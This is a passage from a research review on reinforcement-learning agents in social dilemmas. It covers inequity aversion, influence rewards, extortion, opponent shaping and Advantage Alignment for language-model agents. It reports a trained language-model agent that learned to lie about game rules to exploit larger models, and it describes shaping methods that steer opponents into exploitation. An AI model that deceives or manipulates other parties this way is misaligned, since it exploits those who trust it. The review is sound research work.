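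During training, each agent receives the observations and actions of all the others but not their rewards, which it has to estimate. These estimates can match the true rewards only if all agents earn points for the same events in the same way.

In Cleanup with five agents, averaged over eight training runs, the results were:

| Agents | Apples collected | Apples for the poorest agent |
|---|---|---|
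| No social reward | 248 | 5 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity-averse, estimated rewards with look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 |

The benevolent agents receive extra reward when the others do well, whether or not the payoffs are equal. They collected the most apples, but the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) found a similar split in groups of four trained for the collective reward, where one agent monopolised the apples while another mainly cleaned. The inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards shared both the apples and the work far more evenly.

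The agents with estimated rewards collected more apples than those that saw true rewards only because they also had a look-ahead, which adds the future reward that an agent would expect in the other's position. The look-ahead doubled their harvest, and without it they would have collected fewer apples than the others. Without a look-ahead, an agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples too. Mohamed and colleagues believe that this is why strongly guilty agents with true rewards stopped eating.

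The look-ahead also failed when agents could see only a 15-by-15 window, the size that Hughes and colleagues had used. In Cleanup, the agents without memory earned nothing. Their reward estimates were still accurate, but the look-ahead misjudged positions in parts of the map that an agent had not learned to value. Adding the look-ahead ruined cooperation even among agents with true rewards. The benevolent preference worked better here when the researchers used the estimates to adjust the policy update directly, without changing the reward.

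Mohamed and colleagues also tried having two of the five agents value each apple at 2 points. These two ate about as many apples as the others under every method, including those that used true rewards, so their returns were about twice as high.

### When ignoring the others gives the highest welfare

The collective return can be large even when one agent gets nothing, so Mohamed and colleagues also report Nash welfare, a measure based on the geometric mean of the agents' returns. If five agents earn 100 points each, Nash welfare is 100. If they earn 200, 200, 100, 0 and 0, the total is the same but Nash welfare is about 20. Nash welfare rises when the group produces more and when it divides the same total more evenly.

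They also included a control that used no information about other agents. It added a multiple of the agent's own smoothed reward to its reward. This makes every apple worth more by the same factor, but gives the agent no reason to care whether anyone else eats. In Harvest with seven agents, the control had the highest Nash welfare and the best-off poorest agent:

| Agents in Harvest | Collective return | Nash welfare | Poorest agent | Average step at which agents ate |
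|---|---|---|---|---|
| No social reward | 211 | 30.1 | 27.9 | 46 |
| Own reward rescaled (control) | 302 | 42.0 | 31.2 | 108 |
| Benevolent, estimated rewards | 416 | 35.9 | 8.5 | 195 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 657 | 5.6 | 0.6 | 195 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | −1,935 | 0.2 | −771 | 88 |

The negative return in the last row can come only from fines, and it varied enormously between training runs. Hughes and colleagues had already found that envious agents waste much of the harvest through fines.

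Selfish agents in Harvest compete for the same apples from similar positions, so they end up with about equally low scores. The agents with no social reward averaged 211/7 = 30.1 points, the same as their Nash welfare, even though they had depleted the apples early in the episode. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* also found high equality in Harvest under every method it tested. The control, which rescaled the reward, kept this equality and harvested somewhat more. Rescaling gives an agent no reason to value other agents' payoffs, so the gain probably came from a change in how well the algorithm learned.

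A rise in Nash welfare in Harvest is therefore not evidence that agents have learned to cooperate out of concern for each other. Without the control, a researcher could have attributed the improvement from 30 to 42 to a social preference, though it required none. To support a claim of such concern, a method would have to beat the control and also change the agents' behaviour, for example by making them eat later. The benevolent agents with estimated rewards ate later and collected more than the control, but their Nash welfare was lower, and with eight runs the uncertainty ranges overlap on all three measures.

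Welfare is more informative in Cleanup, because some agent has to do unrewarded work before any can eat, and researchers can count who does it. Among the inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards, the two poorest did about half of the cleaning, compared with 40% under an even split. The group had high welfare, and researchers can check its division of labour separately from the rewards.

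## Social influence: rewarding agents for changing what others do

Inequity-averse agents must know or estimate what the others earn. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019), Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues proposed an intrinsic reward that depends only on what the others do. An agent receives it when its action changes what another agent is likely to do next. Jaques and colleagues reported that groups with this reward collected more apples in Cleanup and Harvest. But the reward is the same whether the change helps or harms the other agent. Later tests with a different learning algorithm found little or no benefit.

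### The counterfactual question

The reward is based on a counterfactual question, meaning a question about something that did not happen: how would the other agent's action have changed if I had acted differently? Suppose agent j can take agent k's action into account before choosing its own. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Record the probability of each of j's actions, given what k actually did.
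2. Substitute each of the actions k could have taken, keep everything else fixed (including what j sees and remembers), and record j's probabilities again.
3. Average the results, weighting each of k's actions by how likely k was to choose it. This average describes how j would act without knowing what k did.
4. Measure how far the probabilities from step 1 are from the average.

The usual measure in step 4 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two sets of probabilities P and Q over the same actions x, it is

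D(P ‖ Q) = sum over x of P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

It is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as they move apart. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Agent k's influence reward adds up this divergence over all the other agents:

cₖ = sum over j of D( p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) )

Here aₖ and aⱼ are the two agents' actions and sⱼ is what j observes. Suppose j goes left with probability 0.9 after k's first action and 0.1 after its second, and k takes each action half the time, so j goes left with probability 0.5 overall. If k takes the first action, its influence reward is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats. The second action gives the same reward. If j went left half the time whatever k did, the reward would be zero.

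An agent earns more for actions it rarely takes. If k took the first action nine times out of ten, the average probability of j going left would be 0.82. The common action would then earn k about 0.03 nats and the rare one about 1.24. k's average reward would be 0.15 nats, less than the 0.37 it gets by using both actions equally.

This weighted average is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much an observer can learn about one action from the other. In expectation, the influence reward therefore encourages agents to make their actions depend on one another, which Jaques and colleagues expected to improve coordination. They reward each action's own effect rather than the average so that an agent can more easily learn which of its actions mattered. They caution that whether training increases the mutual information depends on how learning unfolds.

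The agent learns from a weighted sum, r = αe + βc, where e is the extrinsic reward and c is the influence reward. The best value of β varied widely. In one Harvest experiment it was 2.521, so an influence of 0.37 nats was worth 0.93 points, almost as much as an apple when α = 1. In the corresponding Cleanup experiment β was 0.62, so the same influence was worth 0.23 points.

### Influence through actions

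All three main experiments used groups of five agents with memory, trained with A3C in the versions of Cleanup and Harvest with fines. In the first experiment, only some agents received the influence reward. These influencers chose their actions first on each step, and the others could respond. The order matters because neither action could count as the cause if two agents could each respond to the other within the same step.

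One baseline was an ordinary A3C group. Another could see the others' actions, as the influence group could, but received no influence reward. Seeing the actions raised the collective reward, and the influence reward eventually raised it significantly further. The influence group's final score was 190 in Cleanup, compared with 89 for ordinary A3C, and 1,073 in Harvest, compared with 485.

The best setting had one influencer in Cleanup and three in Harvest. In Cleanup, the setting also rewarded the other four agents for being influenced, which may have contributed as much to the gain as rewarding the influencer.

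To find out how influence helped, Jaques and colleagues watched recordings of high-scoring groups. In one Cleanup group, most agents wandered about while waiting for apples to appear, but the influencer stood still and moved only to go after an apple. When it set off towards an apple that another agent could not see, that agent could infer that an apple was there. When it stayed put, an agent cleaning the river could infer that none had grown yet. The influencer's movements served as a binary signal, which they compare to the waggle dance of honeybees. They saw a similar effect in Harvest.

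The reward explains why such a signal could develop. If the influencer moved at random, its movements would reveal nothing about the apples, and the others would have no reason to respond. By moving only when apples are available, it gives them a reason to respond and so gains influence. But the recordings do not show how much of the higher score came from the signal. One could measure this by giving the trained agents false information about the influencer's movements and counting how many fewer apples they collect.

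In a smaller test, one agent was shut in a box while another could either let it out or eat from an unlimited supply of apples. Ordinary A3C agents never opened the box. Agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes, usually within the first few steps, and their influence reward rose sharply when they did. The most influential act in this game also helped the other agent, so a harder test would also let the agent lock a free agent in.

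### Influence through messages

In the second experiment, each agent also sent one symbol per step, which all the others received on the next step. The best settings used nine possible symbols in Cleanup and seven in Harvest. The symbols had no meaning at the start and no direct effect on the game. Economists call such communication cheap talk, and earlier studies had found that self-interested agents do not learn to use it effectively.

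Each agent had one policy for acting and another for sending symbols. The acting policy learned only from the extrinsic reward. The symbol policy learned from the weighted sum. Influence was now measured by how much a symbol changed the other agents' actions one step later. In the baseline, both policies learned from the extrinsic reward alone. The groups with the influence reward learned faster and earned a significantly higher collective reward for most of training in both games.

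In Cleanup, the best setting gave the symbol policy no extrinsic reward (α = 0). The agents learned what to send only from whether the others reacted, although they still learned how to act from the apples they ate. This shows that influence can be enough to train useful messages. But the setting came from a random search that varied many parameters at once, so it does not show that adding the extrinsic reward makes the messages worse. In Harvest, the best setting kept the extrinsic reward at full weight.

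Jaques and colleagues then examined what the symbols meant. Agents with the influence reward matched specific symbols to their own actions more consistently than the baseline agents did. Their symbols also predicted what other agents would do next, but only on steps where influence was at least average, and an agent's influence exceeded its average on fewer than one step in ten. The symbols' predictive power on influential steps follows partly from the definition of influence, because a step counts as influential exactly when another agent's action depends on the symbol.

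Agents that responded more to messages also earned more extrinsic reward. Across 100 combinations of settings and seeds, the correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues take this as evidence that the messages gave listeners useful information, but the correlation could also have another cause. For example, a well-chosen learning rate might make agents better at both reading messages and finding apples.

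### Influence through predictions

The first two experiments calculated influence from the other agents' policy networks, which separate owners of the agents would have little reason to share. In the third, each agent learned a model that predicted the others' next actions from their previous actions and its own view of the game. To estimate its influence, the agent gave the model an action it had not taken and compared the resulting prediction with the one for the action it took. Each agent needed to see only the others' actions, not their networks, their rewards or the observations that Mohamed and colleagues supplied during training.

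The predictions were less accurate for agents out of sight, so an agent received influence reward only for those it could see. This gave it a reason to stay near others. Jaques and colleagues consider this reasonable, since people seek company too. However, they also describe an earlier video-game opponent that was designed to maximise its influence on the player's next state and tended to just stay close to the player.

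Learning to predict others might improve a network even without an influence reward, so the baseline agents learned the same predictions but received no reward for influence. They did better than ordinary A3C agents, and the agents with the influence reward did better still. Jaques and colleagues report these final collective rewards, with the scores for inequity aversion taken from Hughes and colleagues:

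| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A3C | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity-averse | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence through predictions | 392 | 588 |

No version of the influence agents surpassed the earlier results in both games, although Jaques and colleagues write that agents with influence surpassed them. The version that relies on predictions is arguably the most realistic, and it beat inequity aversion in Cleanup but not in Harvest. The two versions that beat it in Harvest didn't need access to other agents' rewards, but they did need access to those agents' networks, which is hardly a weaker assumption.

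### Best settings and missing seeds

For each method, the main results show five seeds of the best setting found by a random search. A setting can rank first partly by luck, and error bars across seeds do not reflect this. The influence methods also had more parameters to tune, including the weight β and how quickly it increased during training. Jaques and colleagues gave the baselines an equally large search over the parameters that all methods shared. They also compared the five best settings for each method, and the influence methods still performed better, so a single lucky setting is unlikely to explain the gain.

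In Harvest, they dropped every seed in which one agent never learned to collect apples, as Hughes and colleagues had done. As with tagging in the commons game, a group with an idle agent can have a very high collective reward because fewer agents are harvesting, so without the exclusion a failure to learn would have looked like restraint. But they do not report how many seeds they dropped for each method, and if one method failed this way more often than another, its remaining seeds may not be typical.

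As an alternative, Jaques and colleagues multiplied the collective reward by the equality measure from the commons game. The influence methods again scored highest. Under this measure, a more equal group can score higher than a group with a larger harvest. If four agents collect 200 apples each and the fifth collects none, the total is 800 and equality is 0.8, so the group scores 640. If all five collect 140 apples each, the total is only 700, but equality is 1, so the group scores 700.

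But in a group of five, one idle agent lowers the score by only a fifth if the other four earn equally. If every group in the first Harvest experiment had included an idle agent, their score would have fallen from 1,073 points to about 858, still well above the 485 of ordinary A3C. The equality-weighted score therefore cannot rule out idle agents, and excluding seeds is still necessary.

Jaques and colleagues found much worse inequality when they trained agents partly on one another's rewards. The collective reward rose in both games, but in every Cleanup group that scored above 20 points, at least one of the five agents earned nothing. The influence reward includes no correction for this kind of inequality. Mohamed and colleagues tried to correct a similar imbalance in Escape Room, a game in which some agents must take a penalty to pull a lever so that others can leave. The same agents had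 always taken the penalty, but when the researchers gave each agent a record of who had been ahead in earlier episodes, the agents shared the job.

### A threat can earn as much as a helpful signal

Suppose that in Harvest, agent k points its fining beam at agent j half the time and turns away the other half. If j leaves the apples with probability 0.9 when k aims at it and 0.1 when k turns away, k earns an influence reward of 0.37 nats. Agent k would earn the same reward if walking towards a hidden apple led j to follow with those probabilities. The formula contains only action probabilities, so it does not distinguish driving an agent away from showing it where to eat.

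Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may influence another "in a non-cooperative way", and that cooperation may depend on the environment and on the balance between α and β. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) likewise notes that the reward applies whether or not the influence benefits anyone. The higher collective rewards show that influence was helpful on balance in these two games, but they would not necessarily reveal threats, because a threat that works does not have to be carried out. A fine would lower the collective reward, but aiming the beam without firing it would not.

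Jaques and colleagues argue that messages avoid this problem because a listener can ignore them. The listener's acting policy learns only from its own extrinsic reward, so it should respond only to messages that help it earn more. This argument works if the listener has had time to learn which messages are reliable, and if the speaker can affect the listener only through messages.

The second condition fails when the speaker can also attack. A message that reliably announces a fine is useful to the listener, who earns more by leaving than by staying and being fined. But the listener would be better off if the speaker neither threatened nor fined anyone. In these experiments, the influence reward did not train the acting policy, so it gave agents no extra reason to carry out a threat, though they could still gain apples by driving a rival away.

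The first condition is hard to meet when agents interact only once. Jaques and colleagues say that a speaker in repeated play gains nothing by lying, because listeners would stop responding, and that one-off encounters may be different. But a listener in repeated play may still tolerate some lies. If it gains 1 apple by following a true message and loses 3 by following a false one, it still gains 0.6 apples per message on average when one message in ten is false. Ignoring the speaker is better only when more than a quarter of the messages are false.

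A speaker that benefits from an occasional lie can therefore deceive to some extent. In the best Cleanup setting, the speaker had no motive to lie because its symbol policy received no reward for apples. In Harvest, the symbol policy learned from apple rewards, so the speaker could have had a motive.

Honest messages that help each listener may still harm the group. In Harvest, accurate messages about where apples are would help agents find them faster, but faster harvesting can destroy the orchard. Being free to ignore messages partly protects the listener's own reward, but it doesn't protect the other agents.

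### Tests with other algorithms and tasks

In the master's thesis *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Utrecht University, 2020), Heemskerk combined curiosity with empowerment, an intrinsic reward for control over what happens next. Jaques and colleagues describe social influence as a social form of empowerment. Heemskerk compared several types of agents in Cleanup and Harvest, with and without intrinsic motivation, using PPO instead of A3C. Heemskerk found no conclusive evidence that intrinsic motivation significantly changed the results, and PPO failed altogether in Harvest.

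These results are weak evidence against the original claim. Heemskerk did not tune the parameters, whereas Jaques and colleagues searched for the best ones. The best weight on influence differed severalfold between experiments, so an untuned weight could be unsuitable and hide a real benefit. If PPO cannot learn Harvest at the chosen settings, the results from that game are also little evidence of what an added reward could do for an agent that can learn it. The thesis does show that adding intrinsic motivation to a common algorithm without tuning is not enough to produce a clear gain.

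The public code does not settle the matter either. *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, a repository hosted by the GitHub user timf34, contains a copy of the open-source versions of Cleanup and Harvest that Eugene Vinitsky and Jaques first developed and Heemskerk later extended. Its documentation includes results only for untuned PPO, and according to that documentation, A3C "remains untested".

Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023), in *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, addressed the lack of tuning by running a separate parameter search for each method. They trained groups of five agents with PPO. With the influence method, every agent learned to predict the others and received a reward for influencing those it could see. In Cleanup, influence improved only marginally on plain PPO and did about as well as a curiosity reward. Groups whose agents could see one another's rewards did better.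 In Harvest, most methods did about equally well.

The link with curiosity suggests that part of the original gain may have come from exploration. An agent rewarded for influence may explore more and so discover cleaning sooner, even if its actions carry no information for others. Jaques and colleagues used no baseline with an exploration reward, so their experiments could not separate this effect from coordination.

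However, Xiang and colleagues trained for at most one million steps, whereas Jaques and colleagues had introduced the influence reward gradually, over 20 million to 350 million steps in their first experiment. The 2023 test therefore gives evidence about what influence adds early in training, but it stopped long before the original agents received the reward at full strength. A decisive replication would compare A3C and PPO, tune both, train them for equally long, and include curiosity as a baseline.

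Fayad and Ibrahim (2021), in *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*, tested the influence reward on two team tasks with rare rewards. In one, two agents had to push a heavy box to a wall together. In the other, they had to operate switches to reach a particular room. Over ten runs, the results were:

| Method | Box task, average score (standard deviation) | Room task, success rate |
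|---|---|---|
| Fayad and Ibrahim's method | 147 (34) | 68% |
| EDTI, another influence-based method | 136 (45) | 34% |
| Social influence | 87 (66) | 25% |
| EITI, another influence-based method | 75 (79) | 46% |

Social influence came third in one task and last in the other. Both tasks require coordination, which the reward should improve, but neither is a social dilemma. The comparison also comes from researchers presenting a competing method. The results are evidence against the idea that influence helps wherever agents must coordinate, but they do not test how well it works when agents' interests conflict.

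### Rewarding only useful influence

Later methods have tried to direct influence towards a purpose. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists some that reward agents for encouraging beneficial behaviour in others, discouraging undesirable actions or changing the others' returns. Such rewards could distinguish a helpful signal from a threat, but someone has to decide what counts as beneficial. If that depends on what the other agents earn, the method needs access to their rewards, which Jaques and colleagues wanted to do without.

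*PIMAEX* (2025) lets the influenced agent make that judgment. An agent rewards its peers only when their influence leads it to discover new states. The method combines influence with curiosity and aims to improve exploration in games where rewards are rare or misleading. Novelty is a poor measure of benefit, however, because an agent that flees from a threat into an unfamiliar corner has also reached a new state. If the influenced agent rewarded its peers based on its own extrinsic gain instead, unhelpful influence would be rewarded less, but a selfish agent would have no reason to give those rewards honestly.

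*Wanting to be Understood* (2025) rewards agents both for influencing each other and for being influenced. Jaques and colleagues had found a version of this useful in Cleanup, where their best setting rewarded the agents that responded. Rewarding the listener makes communication easier to establish, but it weakens the safeguard in their argument about messages, because the listener no longer responds only when a message helps it collect apples.

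## Exploiting another learner: from the repeated prisoner's dilemma to language models

With the influence reward, an agent receives reward for changing what another agent does next, but an agent can gain more by changing what the other agent learns. A learner shifts towards behaviour that has brought it more reward, so an agent that controls part of that reward can steer the learner towards a policy that mainly benefits the steering agent.

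### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players meet for many rounds and can respond to each other's earlier moves. With the payoffs used earlier (R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4), each cooperative move lowers a player's own payoff by 1 point and raises the other player's by 3.

Game theorists had generally assumed that no simple strategy could force an unfair division in this game. Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that such strategies exist. If Alice uses one against Bob, then whatever Bob does, their average payoffs s_A and s_B satisfy

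s_A − P = χ (s_B − P)

Each side of the equation contains a surplus, the amount by which a player's average payoff exceeds the payoff for mutual defection. Alice's surplus is χ times Bob's, and *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) calls this extortion when χ is greater than 1. Alice needs to remember only the previous round to enforce the equation.

One strategy with χ = 3 is very simple. After Bob defects, Alice always defects, and after he cooperates, she cooperates with probability 0.6. In the long run, the averages are:

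| How often Bob cooperates | Bob's average | Alice's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Half the time | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Always | 1.8 | 3.4 |

In the last row, Bob's surplus is 0.8 and Alice's is 2.4. Bob loses 1 point each time he cooperates but gains 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points on average. Cooperating slightly more often therefore earns him more, so a learning Bob keeps moving in that direction until he cooperates in every round. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) notes that full cooperation is the best reply to extortion and gives the extorter more than R. Bob earns more than he would by defecting, but much less than the 3 points he would get from a fair partner.

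Alice, however, has to keep her strategy fixed. If she also followed her immediate reward, she would learn that defecting against a reliable cooperator earns 4 points, and would stop cooperating altogether. Bob would then have no reason to keep cooperating.

According to *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021), if Bob understands what Alice is doing, he can instead refuse to cooperate, which lowers both scores, until she offers better terms. The two are then in an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with less. Extortion also fails when both players use it, because if each player's surplus must be three times the other's, both surpluses must be zero. *The Art of War* cites work showing that strategies of this class are generally unstable in evolving populations, but can do well if players recognise whom they are facing.

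Experiments with people have given conflicting results. In a laboratory study by Hilbe and colleagues, people cooperated only half as often with extortionate strategies as with generous ones, and the generous strategies earned more. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports the opposite ranking and suggests that participants in the earlier study may have had too little opportunity to learn. If so, those who resisted extortion might have given in with more time.

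### Learning to shape another learner

Press and Dyson found their strategies by algebra. An agent can also find such strategies through training if it accounts for how the other agent learns, an approach called opponent shaping. Foerster, Chen and colleagues introduced it in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA, 2018).

If Alice uses LOLA, each of her updates has three steps:

1. She calculates how Bob's next update will change his policy, using the gradient of his return.
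2. She evaluates her own return against the policy Bob will have after that update.
3. She differentiates this return with respect to her own policy, including the effect of her policy on Bob's update.

An independent learner with policy a increases V_A(a, b), where b is Bob's current policy. LOLA instead increases V_A(a, b + η ∂V_B/∂b), where η is the size of Bob's learning step. The derivative of LOLA's objective with respect to a has an extra term, which is large when Alice's policy strongly affects what Bob learns and Bob's policy strongly affects Alice's reward.

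In a simplified example, Alice returns a cooperative move with probability a, and Bob cooperates in a share b of rounds. In the long run, Alice averages 1 + (3 − a)b and Bob averages 1 + (3a − 1)b. Both a and b start at 0.5.

If Bob's policy stayed the same, raising a to 0.6 would cut Alice's average from 2.25 to 2.20, so an independent learner would reciprocate less. With η = 0.1, however, Bob's next update takes b to 0.55 if a is 0.5, and to 0.58 if a is 0.6. Against the updated Bob, Alice would average 2.375 with a = 0.5 and 2.392 with a = 0.6. She therefore gains by reciprocating more, because Bob then learns to cooperate more.

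This agrees with what happens in the full game. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) recount in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* that small networks that learn independently tend to end up always defecting, while LOLA learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

The same calculation can lead to extortion when the shaping agent looks further ahead. In the example, Bob learns to cooperate whenever a is above one third. Once he always cooperates, Alice averages 4 − a and Bob 3a, so with a = 0.4 she gets 3.6 and he gets 1.2. If Alice cares about the whole of Bob's training, and not just his next update, she therefore has a reason to reciprocate only as much as it takes to keep him learning to cooperate.

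*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) treats the other agent's training as a game in its own right, in which each move is a new policy and each reward is the return from an entire episode. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the shaping agent learned to extort naive learners, but two shaping agents trained together cooperated. Piche and colleagues report that ShapeLLM, a 2025 method, applied this approach to language-model agents, which could steer opponents into exploitable positions.

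### Payments that stop once they have worked

Agents can also shape one another openly, by transferring reward. In Learning to Incentivize Others, a method Yang and colleagues published in 2020, each agent can give some of its reward to another and learns how the transfer will change the recipient's policy. The aim is to encourage cooperation that the game itself does not reward. Chelărescu's 2021 Edinburgh master's thesis, *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed that these transfers can also leave the recipient worse off than without them.

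In Chelărescu's two-agent version of Escape Room, one agent loses 1 point by pulling the lever, and the other earns 1.1 points by leaving instead of the usual 10. If the agent that leaves gave the other between 1 and 1.1 points, both would do better than if they did nothing. Independent learners stayed where they were and earned 0.

One agent paid the other to pull the lever, then learned that it could stop paying and the other would still pull it. The lever-puller did so at a loss, while its partner kept the whole reward for leaving.

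Under extortion, Bob gives the best possible reply to Alice's strategy, but the lever-puller could have done better by staying put, which would have earned it 0. The two policies were therefore not in equilibrium, and the exploitation depended on the lever-puller not relearning after the payments stopped.

Chelărescu measures exploitation as the return an agent would earn among independent learners minus what it earns with payments included, or zero if the difference is negative. The measure depends heavily on how well independent learners do. In the original game, where leaving earns 10 points, independent agents both went straight to the closed door and lost 1 point each. An unpaid lever-puller would also lose 1 point, so its measured exploitation would be zero.

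To reduce exploitation, Chelărescu gave agents an extra action that rejects incoming payments. Exploitation fell, but so did cooperation, and both agents returned to doing nothing. The rules may have contributed to this, because a sender still lost its payment when the recipient rejected it. With only 0.1 points to share, a few rejected payments would wipe out any gain.

In a two-agent version of Cleanup, the agent that cleaned the river earned about 100 points, while the agent that collected apples and paid for the cleaning ended up at −60. Independent learners earned 5 each. When the payer tried to pay less, the cleaner stopped working. Letting agents reject payments would not have helped, because the problem was that one agent paid too much.

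### What ordinary training does to language models

The agents in these experiments began with no knowledge of social life, but language models have learned from human text, and their developers have trained them to be helpful. This could make them cooperate from the start. Piche and colleagues tested whether this tendency persists when the models learn from their own rewards.

They trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, adjusting only a small set of added weights. The training method, multi-agent GRPO, plays several games from the same random starting conditions and judges an agent's moves by comparing its return with the average from the other games. Each agent's reward was its own score, and its opponent was a copy of the same model. The models played three games, each lasting ten rounds:

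- In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs were R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 5. The researchers called the moves A and B so that the models would not recognise the game.
- In Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points to an agent, and both agents see all the values.
- In Trust-and-Split, two agents divide 10 coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the one with the winning hand values a coin at 10 points, the other at 1. They exchange one message each before making their claims.

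In the two splitting games, each agent receives everything it claims if the claims fit within the supply. Otherwise the agents share the items in proportion to their claims. If both agents in Trust-and-Split claim all 10 coins, each gets 5, worth 50 points to one agent and 5 to the other. Since the winning hand changes from round to round, each averages 27.5 points. If they report their hands honestly and leave all the coins to the agent that values them more, each averages 50.

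Ordinary training led every model family to greedy play in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models started above the score for mutual defection and drifted down to it. In the splitting games, the Qwen models did better for a while before turning greedy, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and went straight to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, agents learned to tell the truth about their hands, but neither had a reason to act on what it heard, so both still claimed every coin.

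### How Advantage Alignment changes the update

LOLA is impractical for language models because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters. Piche and colleagues instead adapted Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues had developed for small networks. The method assumes that the other agent tends to choose actions with higher expected returns, so it can shape that agent without differentiating through the agent's update.

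An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than expected. Ordinary training strengthens an action in proportion to its advantage for the agent that took it. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

A_t + βγ B_t × (sum over earlier rounds k of γ^(t−k) A_k)

Here A_t and B_t are the agent's and its partner's advantages in round t, and β sets the strength of the added term. The sum measures how well the agent has done so far, with more weight on recent rounds.

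Suppose the partner defected in the previous round, which gave the agent an advantage of −2. The agent now defects, with an advantage of 0.5 for itself and −3 for its partner. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the values used for the prisoner's dilemma, the sum is −1.8 and the added term is 0.5 × 0.9 × (−3) × (−1.8) = 2.43. Training therefore strengthens the defection by 2.93 instead of 0.5. If the previous round had gone well, with an advantage of 2, the added term would be −2.43 and the total −1.93, so training would discourage the same defection even though it benefited the agent. The agent learns to help its partner after good rounds and to hurt it after bad ones.

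When β, the strength of the added term, was zero, every training run ended in greedy play. When β was too large, agents increased the term in an unintended way, by producing negative advantages for themselves. The method also needs both agents' rewards during training, though not afterward. A single developer can easily supply them, but competing companies may not want to.

### How the trained models fared against greedy partners

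Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment using eight seeds, and then paired the resulting models with other agents. In Split No-Comm, the cooperative and greedy agents followed fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, the researchers trained the cooperative agents on the sum of both rewards and the greedy ones on individual reward. The average scores per round were:

| First agent and partner | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
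|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperative and greedy | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperative | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |

A greedy agent earns far more from an unconditional cooperator than from a model trained with Advantage Alignment. In Trust-and-Split, it earns 30.0 points against the trained model, less than the 41.6 points that two trained models each earn by cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained model lost only the first round to a defector, because it started by cooperating.

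The fourth row is less favorable. The models earned more than unconditional cooperators in both games, by about 31 points in Split No-Comm. Piche and colleagues call this partial exploitation. The models took much less than a greedy agent does, but the method rewards partners for resisting exploitation as well as for cooperating.

The averages also obscure failed runs. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight seeds ended in greedy play. If those two earned 27.5 points, the other six averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50.

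In a harder test, Piche and colleagues froze one model and trained a new Qwen agent to earn as much as possible against it, as other researchers had done with Go programs. Against OpenAI's far larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, the new agent began to profit after about 50 training steps. It learned to lie about the rules: when it had scissors and its opponent had rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim and used its reasoning for arithmetic. GPT-5 nano, another OpenAI model, accepted a similar lie in a single training run.

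The same training against a frozen Advantage Alignment model produced cooperation instead. The new agent found no way to profit from greed, because the frozen model responded to greed by claiming more for itself. This is good evidence that the model is robust to one kind of learner, although a different learning method or longer training might still expose a weakness.

Models prompted to play tit-for-tat did so in the prisoner's dilemma but cooperated less reliably in the splitting games, where an agent has to judge whether a claim was fair. Advantage Alignment also depended on other parts of the training. Without practice against older versions of the model, average scores in Split No-Comm fell from 111 to 83, the greedy level. With the Qwen settings, all three runs on another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down and produced malformed output. So far, the method has succeeded only with one model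 family and in two-player games.

### Reciprocity without access to the partner's rewards

Advantage Alignment needs the partner's rewards during training. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) try to remove this requirement in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*. Their agents are small networks trained by reinforcement learning, not language models. Each agent uses its own reward to learn the value Q of a pair of actions, its own and its partner's, and a second model predicts how the partner will respond to each action.

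To estimate the partner's interests, the agent puts itself in the partner's place and applies its own values with the two actions swapped. The cooperative policy aims to maximise

Q(own action, partner's action) + α Q(predicted partner's action, own action)

A second policy subtracts the last term and so learns to hurt the partner. The idea resembles the estimated rewards of Mohamed and colleagues, and also assumes that both agents face roughly the same kind of game. It still worked when the two agents' payoffs differed in size but were ranked in the same order.

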